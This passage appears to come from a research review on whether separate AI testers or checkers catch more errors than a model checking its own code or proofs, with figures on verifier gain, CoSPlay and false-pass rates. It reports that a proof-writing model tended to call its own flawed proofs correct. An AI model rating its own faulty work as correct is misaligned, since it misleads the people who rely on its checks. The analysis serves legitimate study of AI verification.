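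The main measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. It estimates how much accuracy would improve if the first model kept trying until the checker accepted an answer. If the first model is right 60% of the time and the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, then 77% of accepted answers are right and the gain is 17 points. If the checker accepts only 20% of wrong answers, the gain rises to 27 points.

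Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from checking their own answers, a little more from checking answers by other models in the same family, and most from checking answers by models in other families. Checkers also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were similar in wording to their own. Training in reasoning made models better at checking other families' answers but worse at checking their own.

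This is encouraging for a separate tester, but the comparison also changes which models' answers the checker evaluates. A strong model checking its own answers gets mostly correct ones, and the remaining mistakes may be subtle. When it checks answers from other model families, many come from weaker models. The next table shows what happens if a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them.

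| Accuracy of the model being checked | Accuracy of accepted answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 32 points |
| 90% | 98% | 8 points |

The same checking skill produces four times the gain when it checks the weaker model's solutions, so some of the advantage of checking other model families could come from having more errors to remove. The finding about similar solutions has a related problem, since two strong models may write similar solutions and also make errors that are harder to spot.

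Strong reasoning models may also gain little from an extra round of self-checking because they already check their work while writing a solution, which leaves fewer errors to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from the DeepSeek family, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

The study also defines "family" loosely. Its DeepSeek models are Qwen models further trained on a DeepSeek model's outputs, and it counts a base model and its later trained version as two families. Some "cross-family" pairs therefore share most of their early training. Separate results for those pairs would be useful because they resemble a coder and tester that start from one model and then diverge.

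### A proof-writer that approves its own mistakes

The clearest case of a separate checker catching what a model misses in its own work comes from mathematics. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked a model to write a proof and then assess it in the same answer. The model tended to call the proof correct even when a dedicated checker could easily find flaws. They report this as an observation, without a rate.

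The checker was trained on proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1, and it earned more reward the closer its score came to theirs. A further check penalised it for inventing flaws to justify a low score. It therefore had practice and outside information that an ordinary proof-writer lacked, and these may have mattered more than its separate weights.

The next stage of the work supports the same conclusion. Shao and colleagues trained the proof-writer to assess its own proofs, giving 76% of the reward to the proof and 24% to the assessment. If the checker gives a proof 0, the writer receives 0.24 for an assessment that identifies the failure and explains it correctly, and nothing for one that rates the proof as perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment receives 1.

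For the hardest problems, a single model then wrote and checked the proofs. According to expert graders, it fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved passed all 64 of its own checks. It usually identified real flaws in its other proofs, so a model can evidently learn to find faults in its own work.

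Separate models were still useful during training, because the writer couldn't change the checker that scored it. But the two were closely related, because the writer started each cycle from the checker's weights. The writer's poor self-assessment may have come from later training in proof-writing, or from having to judge a proof straight after writing it. Shao and colleagues didn't distinguish between these explanations.

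### One model with no outside answers

*CoSPlay* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to write both code and tests, without trusted tests, reference solutions or further training. The model first lists possible approaches to a task and ways each could fail. It then writes 16 programs and 16 tests, with half the test inputs aimed at those failures. It works out the answer for each input four times and keeps the test only if at least three answers agree.

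CoSPlay runs every program on every test and makes up to five rounds of changes. In each round, the model:

- replaces programs that fail every test;
- rewrites the test that the fewest programs pass, leaving aside tests that none pass, in case the test and those programs share a mistake;
- repairs programs that fail the most widely passed test, leaving aside tests that all of them pass;
- replaces tests that every program passes or every program fails.

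If several programs tie at the end, CoSPlay runs them on new inputs and picks one from the largest group that gives the same outputs.

The results below are averages over four coding benchmarks. The last column shows the share of problems the system solves with the program it finally picks.

| Model | Test accuracy | Average program accuracy | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.6 | 19.0 | 22.1 |
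| Qwen2.5-7B with CoSPlay | 78.3 | 23.3 | 33.2 |
| CURE-7B | 54.9 | 22.5 | 32.9 |
| CURE-7B with CoSPlay | 78.3 | 27.7 | 38.6 |

A single model that checked its own work, with no extra training, matched one trained on about 4,500 problems with trusted tests, though it used much more computation per task. This is good evidence that a model's own tests contain useful information. The method also improved CURE, so training and repeated checking seem to help in different ways.

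But agreement is much easier to achieve than correctness. Over five rounds, programs passed more and more of the tests, yet average program accuracy rose by only 4.3 points. On Codeforces, the hardest of the four benchmarks, 85% of the 7B model's tests were correct, but it solved only 16.8% of the problems. Either many of the tests were too weak to expose its errors, or the model had no correct program to choose. Keeping only inputs on which the model's outputs agree also favours easy inputs, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge for the inputs aimed at likely failures.

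Hu and colleagues derive the same condition as CURE's developers for when the number of tests passed can be trusted. At the 14B model's measured rates, only about one test in eight had to be correct. If a shared misreading led wrong programs to pass 60% of the wrong tests on some task, and nothing else changed, nearly half the tests would have to be correct. Most of the tests on such a task would probably be wrong, and the four-answer check wouldn't detect this if the model made the same mistake each time.

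### What could make the tester more independent

Developers could try to reduce shared mistakes in several ways. Researchers have measured something relevant to each, but the evidence is mostly indirect.

| Change | What researchers have measured | What they haven't compared |
|---|---|---|
| Add ground truth | Chauhan and colleagues partly corrected one planted misreading, but did much less for one the model made nearly every time | How often a trained coder and tester share mistakes with and without it |
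| Give opposing rewards | The UTRL and Code-A1 testers learned to catch more bugs | Whether the bugs they still miss are the coder's own misreadings |
| Change what the tester reads | Konstantinou and colleagues found that untrained testers caught more faults if they hadn't seen the faulty code | Shared mistakes in trained testers with and without the code |
| Use another model family | Nogueira and colleagues compared programs, and Lu and colleagues compared judgments of answers | Equally skilled testers from the same family and another one |

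The evidence closest to the coder-tester case concerns what the tester reads. Konstantinou and colleagues used the same model and varied only whether it wrote tests before or after the faulty code. Writing the tests first worked better, even when they asked the model to reason step by step. A fresh conversation may therefore provide some of the independence that people expect from a second model.

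Even when the model writing the tests hadn't seen the code, it missed three quarters of the faults, although the researchers had deliberately chosen wrong programs that failed few of the reference tests. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) leaves open whether a separate context is enough or whether the tester must also be a different model. It also warns that a second agent can inherit a misunderstanding by reading the first agent's code, explanation or tests.

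The results for FixAudit and Code-A1 suggest that seeing the code can help a tester trained to use it, so whether seeing the code does more good than harm probably depends on the tester's training.

### Two readings, and how to tell them apart

One could argue that even a partly independent tester prevents many false passes. Mixed groups of models share fewer failures, models check output from other model families better than their own, and a tester that gets no reward when the coder succeeds has an incentive to find mistakes. UTRL's tester also worked on programs written by other models.

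A sceptic could reply that using a second copy of the same checkpoint as the tester adds little new evidence and makes the result look more trustworthy than it is. People may treat a pass as independent confirmation when both models have made the same mistake. On this view, much of the apparent benefit of a separate tester comes from better training at writing tests. Better training could also explain why CURE's 4B tester helped GPT models more than their own tests did.

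Both readings predict that the coder and tester will often agree, but they predict different false-pass rates. The false-pass rate is the share of programs that pass every test the tester wrote, among those that fail trusted tests from outside the pair. For example, if a coder writes 100 programs and 40 are wrong, the rate is the share of those 40 that pass all the tester's tests.

| Tester | Right programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | False-pass rate | Passing programs that are right |
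|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model as the coder | 54 | 20 | 50% | 73% |
| Separate, if the optimist is right | 54 | 10 | 25% | 84% |
| Separate, if the sceptic is right | 54 | 20 | 50% | 73% |

In the last row, a user who assumed that the separate tester had cut the false-pass rate to 25% would think a passing program had an 84% chance of being correct, when the true chance is 73%. Adding the second model would have raised the user's confidence without improving the code.

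The false-pass rate needs to be reported alongside the share of correct programs that the tests reject, because a tester that fails every program would have a false-pass rate of zero. The rate also depends on the number of tests, since a longer set gives a wrong program more chances to fail.

A fair comparison should give every tester the same programs and the same information, and have each write the same number of tests. The testers should include the shared policy, a separate copy trained on the same programs with the same rewards, and a model from another family with similar test accuracy. If the separate copy has fewer false passes than the shared policy without rejecting more correct programs, separate weights help. If only the model from another family does better, the benefit comes from its different origin. With 400 wrong programs from different tasks, a false-pass rate near 50%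 would have a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so a ten-point difference would be easy to see.

A trusted solution can then help explain each false pass. If the trusted solution fails a test that the wrong program passes, the coder and tester probably share a mistake. If it passes every test, the tests are correct but too weak. Weak tests can still reflect a shared blind spot, because if the coder and tester both overlook repeated numbers, the tests may never include any.

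The outside tests also have to be demanding. The eight human-written tests that missed the repeated triple would have counted that program as correct and hidden the false pass. Tests written by a model closely related to the coder could also hide false passes, because they share the coder's mistakes.
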